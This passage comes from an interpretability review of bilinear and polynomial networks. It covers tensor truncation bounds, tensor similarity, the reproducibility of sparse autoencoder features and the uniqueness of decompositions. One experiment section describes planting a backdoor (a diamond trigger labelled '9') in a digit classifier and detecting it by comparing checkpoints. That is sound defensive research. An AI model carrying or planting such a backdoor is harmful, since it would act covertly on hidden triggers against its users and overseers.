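As in a tensor train, the squared error from deleting directions at one copy of a bond is the sum of their squared singular values. The unfolded stack has 2^(L+1) − 1 bonds, or 15 for three layers, and the total squared error is at most the sum of the squared errors at each bond. For three layers, deleting at most a fraction ε²/15 of the sum of squared singular values at each bond therefore keeps the relative error within ε. *Singular value decompositions over $\ast$-algebras with applications to tensor decompositions* (2026) states the same rule for general trees, allowing an error of ε‖A‖/√b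 at each of b edges. The lowest bond of the three-layer stack has eight copies, so an error there counts eight times.

Dooms and colleagues write the condition differently, as

‖Gᵢ‖² − ‖Gᵢ′‖² ≤ ε²‖Gᵢ‖² / (2^(L+1) − 1),

where G′ is the truncated Gram matrix and the norm is the Frobenius norm. If the eigenvalues of G are squared singular values, this condition adds up their fourth powers and is too lenient. Take the simplest case, a matrix with no bilinear layers and a single bond, and let it have one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1. Deleting the hundred small ones satisfies the condition for ε = 0.1, but the relative error is 0.71. The bound holds if one replaces the squared norms of G and G′ with their traces.

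Truncation is also close to optimal. *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (2018), one of the sources for the proof, calls the result a quasi-best approximation. The truncation error at any single bond is no larger than the error of any tree with the same bond dimensions, so for three layers the total error of truncation is at most √15, or about 3.9, times the smallest possible. These guarantees apply to error in the tensor's norm, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work.

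### A three-layer digit classifier

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, using greyscale images with added noise. Their stacks were slightly less accurate than networks with ReLU activations at every depth:

| Bilinear or ReLU layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of bilinear layers | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

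A linear model reached only 23 percent. In the three-layer stack, removing about 70 percent of the bond dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90 percent reduced it slightly. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why the loss dipped near 90 percent, but suggest that the weak directions may contain spurious correlations that do more harm when only partly removed.

They also computed an effective dimension for each bond, which gives little weight to directions with small singular values. The comparison is with a singular value decomposition of each layer by itself:

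| Bond, from input to output | Layer by layer | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| First | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Second | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Third | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth | 229.2 | 5.7 |

No layer has low rank on its own, but the whole stack relies heavily on only a few directions at each bond. The effective dimension does not measure how many directions the classifier needs. Removing 70 percent of the dimensions leaves a bond of width 256 with about 77 on average, and removing 90 percent leaves about 26. The constant input accounts for much of the norm and lowers the effective dimensions. Without it, they are about 14 at every bond.

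After diagonalisation, the rows of the embedding look like image patterns, some resembling rough digits and others detecting edges in one place. The constant stays in its own dimension, although the algorithm doesn't require this. In the first two layers, products with the constant make up about 90 percent of the norm of the interaction matrices. Multiplying a feature by 1 leaves it unchanged, so these layers mostly add patterns linearly. The third layer is denser and combines many patterns.

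This near-linearity makes it possible to trace features back to pixels. Dooms and colleagues took the leading eigenvector of the last layer's interaction matrix for each digit and followed only the linear part of the earlier layers. The resulting images look like typical digits. The second positive eigenvector often shows a digit's most salient stroke, and the negative ones show strokes that would turn it into another digit, such as a line closing the top of a 5 to make a 9. They also used these features to explain one prediction, for a 3 that looked much like a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect favoured 9, but many small negative ones counted against it, so 3 came out slightly ahead.

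The experiment is a weak test of features that arise from several layers, because the first two layers do little multiplication. This stack is close to a single bilinear layer, and the single-layer model is only 1.6 percentage points less accurate. If earlier layers multiplied features more, tracing only the linear part would miss much of the computation. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret for this reason.

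### Perpendicular directions and dense connections

The new basis vectors are singular vectors, so they are always perpendicular. A bond of width 256 therefore has at most 256 directions, and these cannot include two features that overlap. The inner product on the pixels also does not account for how pixels vary together in real images, and Dooms and colleagues plan to include the data in the decomposition.

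The algorithm reduces the number of directions at each bond but not the number of connections between them. After truncation, a direction in one layer can still depend on nearly every pair of directions in the layer below, which makes later features hard to describe in terms of earlier ones. A further rotation at each bond could make the cores sparser, but the directions would still have to be perpendicular, which limits how far one can reduce both directions and connections.

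Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a description length for networks that includes the wiring as well as the weights. Their example is a linear model that classifies animals and their colours. It takes 2,096 bits as one dense matrix and 1,824 bits when split into three parts. Removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and colour parts reduces this to 1,744 bits without changing the widths of the remaining bonds. An algorithm that only narrows bonds would therefore have no basis for choosing the last version. Gauderis and colleagues add that a shorter description can still be harder for people to understand.

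The published test also covers only small vision models with an unusual normalisation. Language models usually divide each vector by its own size, which is not a polynomial operation. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average that they can multiply into the weights after training. The approach is even harder to apply to ordinary gated layers. One can stack a gated layer's three weight matrices into a third-order tensor, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* points out that one mode of this tensor only labels the matrices and is not used to compute the output. A canonical form of that tensor would therefore not describe the layer's function.

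### Comparing networks without choosing features

Tensor similarity, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoids the choice of a basis by comparing whole networks. It extends the cosine of the angle between two vectors to the tensors A and B of two polynomial networks:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩_M / (‖A‖_M ‖B‖_M).

The subscript M stands for a chosen inner product, and the similarity lies between −1 and 1. If M first fully symmetrises the input modes, the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the one-to-one correspondence between symmetric tensors and polynomials.

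Another choice of M makes the inner product equal to the average of A(x)·B(x), the inner product of the two networks' outputs, when the entries of x are independent standard Gaussian variables. For quadratic layers without a constant input, with symmetric interaction matrices A_k and B_k for output k, this average is

Σ_k (2⟨A_k, B_k⟩ + tr A_k · tr B_k).

The choice of M affects the result. For example, the functions x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of 0 without the traces, but 1/3 with them because neither output is ever negative.

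For stacks of bilinear layers, one can compute an inner product without building the full tensors. Start with G equal to the identity on the input space, and at each layer replace it with

D_A[(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)]D_Bᵀ,

where the subscripts refer to the two networks. The two products in the square brackets correspond to the two ways of pairing the neurons' input vectors. Up to a constant factor that cancels in the similarity, each entry of G is the inner product between one coordinate of network A and one of network B, and the trace of the last G gives ⟨A, B⟩. Changing the basis of a bond, reordering neurons or rescaling them leaves the result unchanged.

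This recursion symmetrises each layer separately, so it gives a similarity of 0 between the two earlier stacks that compute x₁²x₂², one as a product of squares and the other as the square of a product. The Gaussian average would give 1, because it includes pairings of input modes from different branches of the tree, which the recursion leaves out. For deep stacks, a similarity of 1 from the recursion therefore proves that the functions are proportional, but a lower similarity does not prove that they differ.

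The canonical form has the same limitation. At the bond between the two layers, the product of squares has two equal singular values, while the square of a product has only one.

### Experiments with tensor similarity

In the first experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model with one bilinear layer on the SVHN digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. They continued training on all ten as a control, then removed the 9 and finally brought it back. They compared checkpoints using only the slice of the tensor for the output "9". The slices from before the 9 was added resembled those from after it was removed, and both groups were nearly perpendicular to the slices from when the 9 was in the training data. The patterns were much weaker when they compared raw weights or outputs.

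They also trained a second model from a different random start and subtracted the tensor it had before learning the digit 9 from the tensor it had afterwards. When they compared the first model with this difference, they could again see when the first model had learned, forgotten and relearned the digit. The comparison did not require matching the two models' neurons.

For the second experiment, they inserted a backdoor by placing a small black diamond in 10 percent of the training images and labelling those images "9". The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81 percent. The table shows how much more similar checkpoints were within the periods before and after the attack than between them:

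| Comparison | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity requires a checkpoint from before the attack but no images. It does modestly better than comparing raw weights for the whole model and much better for the slice. All the checkpoints came from one continuous run, and little in such a run would reorder the neurons. Comparing raw weights should work much less well between separately trained networks.

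The third experiment used addition modulo 113, a standard task for studying networks that memorise their training examples long before they generalise. The similarities between checkpoints over 100,000 training steps formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial weights, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept changing after it reached perfect validation accuracy, and the frequencies it used to represent numbers settled only near the end of training.

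The fourth experiment followed a small language model, with about 2.9 million parameters, through 101 training checkpoints. The model had two layers of bilinear attention, which replaces the usual softmax with a product of two attention patterns. Tensor similarity divided the training into several periods with sharp transitions, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The experiment does not establish what changed at these transitions, so it is unclear whether they matter for the model's behaviour.

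Gaussian inputs describe text poorly, and two language models could differ mainly on inputs that no text produces. M can instead be chosen to match real data, but the result then depends on that data. In a toy task, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared tensor similarity with the similarity of actual outputs for nine input distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, probably because many weights then had no effect on the answer.

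### Equal functions and undetermined parts

Exact equality is easy to test, even for deep stacks, by evaluating both networks at one random input. Two different polynomials agree only on a set of measure zero, so apart from rounding errors, their outputs at that input differ with probability one. Tensor similarity is more useful for measuring how far apart two functions are than for testing whether they are equal.

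Neither test shows which parts a network has. The earlier sums x₁² + x₂² and ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² come from layers with different neurons, but the layers have a similarity of 1. Gauderis and colleagues make the same point about explanations based only on a model's behaviour, which are the same for two models that produce the same outputs by different mechanisms.

The inner product is linear in each tensor, so we can split it into contributions from individual neurons, but these contributions depend on how the weights divide the function among the neurons. Suppose we compare both layers with a third that computes only x₁², without the trace term. In the first layer, the neuron for x₁² contributes the entire inner product and the other contributes nothing. In the second, each neuron contributes half of the same total. The slices for individual digits avoid this problem because the digit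 labels fix the output basis, while hidden directions have no such labels.

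## Whether extracted features recur across training runs and methods

Two training runs that start from different random weights end at different functions. Uniqueness theorems concern one fixed function and do not determine how similar the two runs' factors will be, so researchers have to measure whether features recur.

Some experiments train the network several times and extract features from each trained copy, which tests training and extraction together. Others train it once and repeat only the extraction. A method that applies a fixed formula to the weights gives the same features every time it runs on the same network, but a method that involves training may not.

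### Eigenvectors of interaction matrices

Pearce and colleagues extract features from a bilinear layer as follows:

1. Choose a direction u in the output space. In a classifier, each class supplies one.
2. Form the interaction matrix Q for that direction.
3. Compute the eigenvectors vᵢ of Q and their eigenvalues λᵢ.

The output along u is then Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)², a weighted sum of squares. Keeping only the k terms with the largest |λᵢ| gives the best rank-k approximation to Q.

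If the eigenvalues all differ, each eigenvector is unique up to sign and length. But the eigenvectors depend on the inner product on the layer's inputs and on the output direction u. For example, if a layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₁x₂, the eigenvectors for y₁ lie along the coordinate axes, while those for y₂ lie at 45° to those axes.

Pearce and colleagues tested repeatability by training handwritten-digit classifiers of several sizes, with five runs per size. Each classifier had a learned embedding, one bilinear layer and an output matrix. The embedding weights turn each eigenvector into an image, and the images of the leading eigenvectors resemble a whole digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two match the bottom segment.

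The top eigenvectors of different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (an angle of 26 to 37 degrees), with higher similarity in larger models. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so chance does not explain the agreement. Random directions are an easy baseline, though, because any two smooth images with ink in the middle of the frame overlap. Comparing the eigenvectors of different digits would show how much of the similarity comes from this overlap.

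The function does not determine the basis of the bond after the embedding, so the agreement must come from training. These classifiers were trained with strong weight decay, which may explain the agreement. Weight decay tends to balance the weights, and with balanced weights the basis can differ only by rotations and reflections, which do not change the eigenvector images.

Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a few are large. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent, so the rest could differ from run to run with almost no effect on accuracy.

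Changing the training recipe changes the features. Without regularisation, the leading eigenvectors put weight on outlying pixels near the edge of the image. These patterns influenced the classifier, since masks that exploited them by altering only edge pixels caused more errors than random masks. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Randomly shifting the images split the features, so the same stroke appeared at different positions in several eigenvectors. The paper is inconsistent about how noise affects rank. Its main text reports that noise lowers the rank of the interaction matrices, but measurements in an appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvalues and weight decay reduces it.

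Stephen Casper challenged researchers to work out how a network labelled handwritten digits. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers needed the data and a hint to find it. With the rule already known, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector v showed the target picture. The negative also counts because (v·x)² has the same value for an image x and its negative. Weaker eigenvectors fitted quirks of the training set and disappeared with more regularisation.

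This task suits the method unusually well because the rule is close to the square of a single projection. If the rule had multiplied two different projections, the eigenvectors would have mixed them. Pearce and colleagues studied a small language model with a similar case, a feature that flips the sentiment of the predicted next word after a negation such as "not". Its interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, as expected for a product of two roughly perpendicular directions. Each eigenvector mixes negation with sentiment, but the formula for recovering a neuron's two input vectors should separate them.

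### Sparse autoencoders on the same network

The output directions in that language model came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to write each activation vector x of a larger network as a sum of a few vectors from a long list called the dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature. In the popular TopK version, an encoder scores every feature and keeps only the k highest scores.

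The eigenvectors depend on the quality of the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and predicted each feature's activation from two of its eigenvectors. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.17 to 0.59 with longer training, although the reconstruction error hardly changed. If the autoencoder's features also vary with its random seed, the eigenvectors will vary with them.

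The features that sparse autoencoders extract vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They matched the features one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The paired autoencoders shared 42 percent of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear explanations, so a single run misses interpretable features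 as well as noisy ones.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency (average cosine similarity after matching) of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language model activations. The two findings are compatible. If 70 percent of the features had a cosine of 0.97 with their partners and the rest had 0.4, the average would be 0.80, yet 30 percent would have no real counterpart. The fraction of shared features is more informative than the average for anyone relying on a particular feature.

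With many more runs, one can estimate how often each feature returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature had a counterpart in about 75 percent of the other runs. They also compared several types of autoencoder, and called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5 percent:

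| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU type is more stable than TopK at about the same reconstruction quality, but it needs almost three times as many active features. Within the TopK type, allowing more active features improves reconstruction and lowers stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds the same trend, with about 64 percent of features stable at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. Longer training helps only up to a point: in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent. When they trained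 autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, so stable features do reflect something that the language model learned.

*Neighbor Crowding* uses six statistics from a single autoencoder training run to partly predict which features will recur in another run. Given one feature that recurs and one that doesn't, the prediction ranks the recurring one higher about 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a prediction based only on how often each feature is active.

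### Sparsity as a source of uniqueness

A sparse autoencoder factors the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors into a dictionary A and a matrix of coefficients F. A matrix can usually be factored in many ways, but requiring F to be sparse can rule out alternatives that mix its rows, because mixing usually makes the sparse columns dense.

Song and colleagues adapt a uniqueness theorem for such factorizations. The factorization is unique up to order and scale if at most s features are active at a time, no two different sets of coefficients with at most s nonzero entries give the same activation vector, and the data contain enough different combinations of features. For a dictionary with at least 2s columns, the second condition means that its k-rank is at least 2s.

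For a dictionary of d features with s active in each example, the theorem uses s·C(d, s)² examples, where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. With 16 features and three active, as in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, that is about 940,000 examples. In that test, a TopK autoencoder reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features after training on 50,000. With 16,384 features and 64 active, the theorem would need about 10³⁶³ examples, and it also assumes exact reconstruction. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but it gives no guarantee for autoencoders of realistic size.

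Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version that allows for error. It requires that, for any two observed inputs, the features active on either one are nearly perpendicular to each other, and that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If two runs both satisfy this and reconstruct the data closely, they have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign. They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input.

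Guided by this theory, they first allowed negative coefficients in the TopK autoencoder, then added a penalty that pushes features towards being perpendicular, and finally used an encoder that refines its output over several iterations. The table shows agreement between runs on synthetic data and on Pythia 160M. "Dictionary" is the average cosine similarity after matching, and "active features" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

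| Version | Synthetic, dictionary | Synthetic, active features | Pythia, dictionary | Pythia, active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the refining encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The last version is almost perfectly repeatable on synthetic data but the least repeatable on Pythia, even though it reconstructs Pythia's activations best. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Or real activations may not be sparse sums over one fixed dictionary, in which case there may be no single correct set of features for different runs to converge on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that runs on different amounts of data converge to the same features, but the proof assumes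 that all the best solutions share the same features, which is the point in doubt.

### The size of the dictionary

Even if training runs with different seeds agreed perfectly, the user would still have to choose how many features the dictionary has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). They compared GPT-2 autoencoders whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

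Small dictionaries were incomplete, since adding certain features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction. Features in large dictionaries could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature vectors of a large dictionary, and it represented each vector with about four of its own 2,304 features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. These splits are rough, because the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance.

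Sparsity encourages a dictionary to learn combinations of features as single features. For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time.

In an exact CP decomposition, the tensor's rank fixes the number of terms, but researchers must choose that number when they approximate a layer with fewer terms than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to present the features of a sparse autoencoder as one valid decomposition among several. This advice seems right for current methods, though it applies less to features that recur in nearly every run.

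### Subspaces that recur when features do not

Features that do not recur across runs are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues find that the unstable features of one run lie mostly in a subspace that also fits the unstable features of other runs. The evidence from GPT-2 is only suggestive, because the unstable features effectively occupy about 60 percent of the dimensions, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal.

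In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general position and 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Terms of a tensor that share a vector behave like the features in the plane.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, observe a similar split with features that are quadratic forms. A bilinear autoencoder computes each feature as zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. It reconstructs xxᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of x, as Σ zᵢWᵢ. A penalty encourages each feature to stay near one value on all but a few inputs.

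They trained three kinds on Qwen 3.5, a 0.8-billion-parameter language model, using 8,192 features each. In the atomic kind, every Wᵢ is a single rank-one matrix. In the composite kind, each Wᵢ combines a few rank-one matrices from a shared list, and in the quadratic kind the combination is unrestricted. The quadratic kind reconstructed the activations best and the atomic kind worst. Five dimensions described most composite features well, whereas the quadratic features consistently had high rank.

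To compare two autoencoders, flatten each Wᵢ into a row of a matrix W. The matrix M = WᵀW then maps xxᵀ to its reconstruction. The overall similarity of two autoencoders is

2 tr(MᵀM′) / (‖M‖² + ‖M′‖²).

The paper writes this formula with WWᵀ instead of WᵀW, but that version depends on how the features are numbered, so it cannot be the subspace comparison the paper describes. A second measure matches features one to one before comparing them. Individual features agreed by 15 to 50 percent between autoencoders of the same kind that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, while overall similarity was above 90 percent when the penalties were similar. Between different kinds of autoencoder, individual features agreed even less, but overall similarity stayed high. These comparisons vary the settings, not the seed, so they show how features depend on the method's assumptions.

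The rotation problem also explains the gap between the two measures for quadratic autoencoders. For any orthogonal matrix O, OW gives the same M as W. In the quadratic kind, OW is also an allowed dictionary, so only the sparsity penalty favours one rotation over another. In the atomic kind, every feature is a single squared projection (wᵢ·x)², so M is the fourth-order tensor Σ wᵢ ⊗ wᵢ ⊗ wᵢ ⊗ wᵢ. A sum of 8,192 such terms in 1,024 dimensions is generically unique, so two atomic autoencoders with exactly the same M would almost always have the same features. The disagreement between the trained atomic autoencoders must therefore come from the small difference between their M's, and an overall similarity of 90 percent is evidently too low to make individual features agree.

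### Decompositions of trained weights

No published study seems to have computed CP or block term decompositions of networks trained from several seeds and compared the factors. The closest work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), splits the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one matrices. It allows more terms than a matrix has rows or columns, and infinitely many such splits exist, so algebra alone does not determine which one to use. The method trains the terms so that only a few are needed for each input and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. An adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. The paper's comparison across seeds repeats the decomposition of one trained model, so it does not test whether separately trained models have the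 same parts.

A study of bilinear layers could separate two causes of disagreement by first computing the tensor similarity of two trained layers, which does not depend on how they divide the function among neurons, and then matching their neurons. If the similarity is low, training has produced different functions. If it is close to 1 and the neurons still differ, the decomposition is either not unique or very sensitive to small changes. Digit classifiers would be a poor choice for this test unless their layers are narrow, because ten outputs are too few to determine the neurons of a wide layer.

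## Whether a unique factor is a meaningful feature

An arbitrary choice of basis cannot create a unique factor, because the terms of a CP decomposition transform with the tensor under every invertible change of basis. Eigenvectors and individual weights do not have this property.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows why the test matters for comparing models. Suppose two language models give the same scores to every next word, and each computes its scores by multiplying a final hidden vector by a readout matrix, so that Λh = Λ′h′ for every input. If both matrices have linearly independent columns and the hidden vectors span their space, exactly one invertible matrix maps h to h′ for every input. Behaviour therefore determines the final hidden coordinates only up to an invertible linear map, so a claim about what the models represent should not depend on the choice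 of coordinates.

An invertible change of basis preserves a limit on the number of rank-one terms in a quadratic function, but it can break a limit on the number of monomials. For example, substituting x₁ = x₁′ + x₂′ and x₂ = x₂′ turns the single monomial x₁x₂ into two, x₁′x₂′ + x₂′². Lee and Kondor therefore build quadratic probes (small classifiers that read a property from hidden vectors) from products of linear forms. On a task about agreement between two tokens, a probe with one such product beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes.

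### The precedent in chemistry

In fluorescence spectroscopy, chemists can match unique factors to known compounds. They shine light of wavelength j on sample i and measure the light emitted at wavelength k. In a dilute solution, each compound absorbs light in proportion to its concentration and to how strongly it absorbs wavelength j. The shape of its emission spectrum does not depend on the excitation wavelength. Its contribution is therefore a product aᵢbⱼc_k, and the contributions of different compounds add up. Rasmus Bro's classic test set has five solutions with different amounts of the amino acids tryptophan, tyrosine and phenylalanine. A three-term CP decomposition of the measurements gives curves that closely match the spectra of the three pure compounds.

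This success depends both on uniqueness and on the physics, which produces a sum of rank-one terms, one for each compound. Uniqueness ensures that a good fit finds those terms and not some other set. In a concentrated solution, the compounds reabsorb part of each other's light, so the data no longer have this form. A three-term fit may still be unique, but its curves need not belong to any compound. Chemists can check whether they do by measuring the pure compounds separately.

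A bilinear layer is also an exact sum of products, but the architecture guarantees that form whatever the layer has learned, so we need a separate reason to think the terms correspond to anything. In their work on bilinear autoencoders, Dooms and colleagues hypothesize that the products of a network's activations are sparse sums of a few quadratic forms, which would provide such a reason if true. They treat this as a working assumption that any dictionary method needs, to be tested by experiment. They also warn that the features of existing autoencoders tend to reflect the assumed geometry instead of the data's own. The structure of the task might also provide a reason, and it is easiest to examine in arithmetic.

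### Unique terms are the layer's own neurons

Suppose a layer with h neurons has a unique decomposition into h terms. The weights already give a decomposition with one term per neuron, so the unique decomposition must be that one. An algorithm that recovered it from the tensor would only return the neurons already in the weight file. This is disappointing because neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly to avoid such "polysemantic" neurons.

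A single neuron shows how a unique factor can mix unrelated features. Let x₁ and x₂ be features of recipes and x₃ and x₄ features of contracts, and suppose no document is both. The neuron

(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₄ + x₃x₂

computes x₁x₂ on recipes and x₃x₄ on contracts, because the last two products are zero on every real document. Its pair of input vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), is unique. A person would sooner describe it as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but algebra does not single out that split, since the two products share an output. In this case the unique description is hard to read and the readable one is not unique. The readable one is better because of a fact about documents, which the tensor does not contain.

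Knowing that the neurons are unique is useful because the hidden units cannot be rotated into a different set that computes the same function, so a study of individual neurons is a study of the function. But uniqueness gives no reason to expect that the neurons will be interpretable.

The objection also loses its force when a layer has more neurons than its function needs. As with the surplus neurons of deep networks, the neurons are then not unique, but a shorter decomposition may be. Take a layer with three squared units, two of which write to the same output direction:

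d₁x₁² + d₂(x₁ + x₂)² + d₂(x₁ − x₂)² = (d₁ + 2d₂)x₁² + 2d₂x₂².

If d₁ and d₂ are not proportional, the two-term sum of squares on the right is unique by Kruskal's theorem. One of its features is x₂, which none of the three units computes. So we learn something new from decomposing a layer exactly when the decomposition given by its own neurons is not unique.

### Shorter approximations need an error measure

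Training rarely leaves neurons that are exactly redundant, so in practice a shorter decomposition is an approximation, and one has to decide which errors matter. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues similarly point out that when comparing networks, the chosen inner product determines which directions in weight space matter.

Suppose a layer writes x₁² and ½x₂² to two perpendicular outputs, and we can keep only one of them. We would keep x₁² if we measured size by the tensor's squared entries. But if x₂ is typically twice as large as x₁ in the data, ½x₂² contributes twice as much to the output, and we would keep it instead. Dooms and colleagues used the first kind of measure to truncate their stack of bilinear layers.

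Using data can destroy uniqueness. The neuron for recipes and contracts has a different tensor from x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but the two give the same output on every document. The distance between their tensors is zero when measured on the data, so both tensors, and every mixture of them, are perfect descriptions.

Some dependence on data seems reasonable if the aim is to explain how a network handles ordinary inputs, but it is less suitable for finding a backdoor, which acts on inputs that the data do not contain. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting a measure that uses no data.

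### Several unique answers for one layer

Different methods can each give a unique answer for the same layer and still disagree. Take again the layer with outputs

y₁ = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² and y₂ = x₁² + 2(x₁ + x₂)².

| Method | What makes the answer unique | Angles of the input directions from the x₁ axis |
|---|---|---|
| CP decomposition | Only two rank-one terms | 0° and 45° |
| Eigenvectors for y₁ | Perpendicular directions that diagonalise y₁ | 32° and −58° |
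| Eigenvectors for y₂ | Perpendicular directions that diagonalise y₂ | 38° and −52° |
| Canonical bond vectors | Perpendicular directions ranked by their share of both outputs | 36° and −54° |

Block terms disagree with eigenvectors in the same way, as the earlier neuron (x₁ + x₂)(2x₁ + 3x₂) showed.

None of these answers is wrong. Eigenvectors and bond vectors show which directions carry most of the output, given a way to measure length, while CP and block terms show which parts add up to the function. There is a good argument for CP and block terms on a bond after a learned embedding, where lengths are arbitrary, but it is weaker when the inputs are pixels, because their lengths have a meaning. Uniqueness holds for every row of the table, so the preference depends on the purpose and the setting.

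### Modular addition, a case with a known answer

To add modulo p, add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p, so that 15 + 12 = 4 modulo 23. Let T(a, b, c) be 1 if a + b = c modulo p, and 0 otherwise. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) defines such a tensor for any finite group. When the order of the group operation does not matter, as in addition, a Fourier basis makes the tensor diagonal. For modular addition this means that

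T(a, b, c) = (1/p) Σ_k ω^(ka) ω^(kb) ω^(−kc), with ω = e^(2πi/p),

where k runs from 0 to p − 1. If a + b − c is a multiple of p, every product in the sum is 1. Otherwise the products are spread evenly around the unit circle and cancel.

Each k contributes one complex rank-one term, a Fourier mode. The p Fourier vectors along each axis of the tensor are linearly independent, so all three Kruskal ranks equal p. Their sum, 3p, is at least 2p + 2, so by Kruskal's theorem T has complex rank p and the Fourier modes are its only decomposition into p rank-one terms. *Fast structured matrix computations* (2016) derives the same rank from the representations of the cyclic group.

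The other canonical methods don't give unique factors for this tensor. The slices of T along any mode are orthogonal and have equal norm, so all singular values are equal and the higher-order singular value decomposition allows any rotation of the factors. The interaction matrix for the answer c swaps a with c − a, so its only eigenvalues are 1 and −1. With p = 23, they occur 12 and 11 times, so the eigenvectors are almost entirely undetermined.

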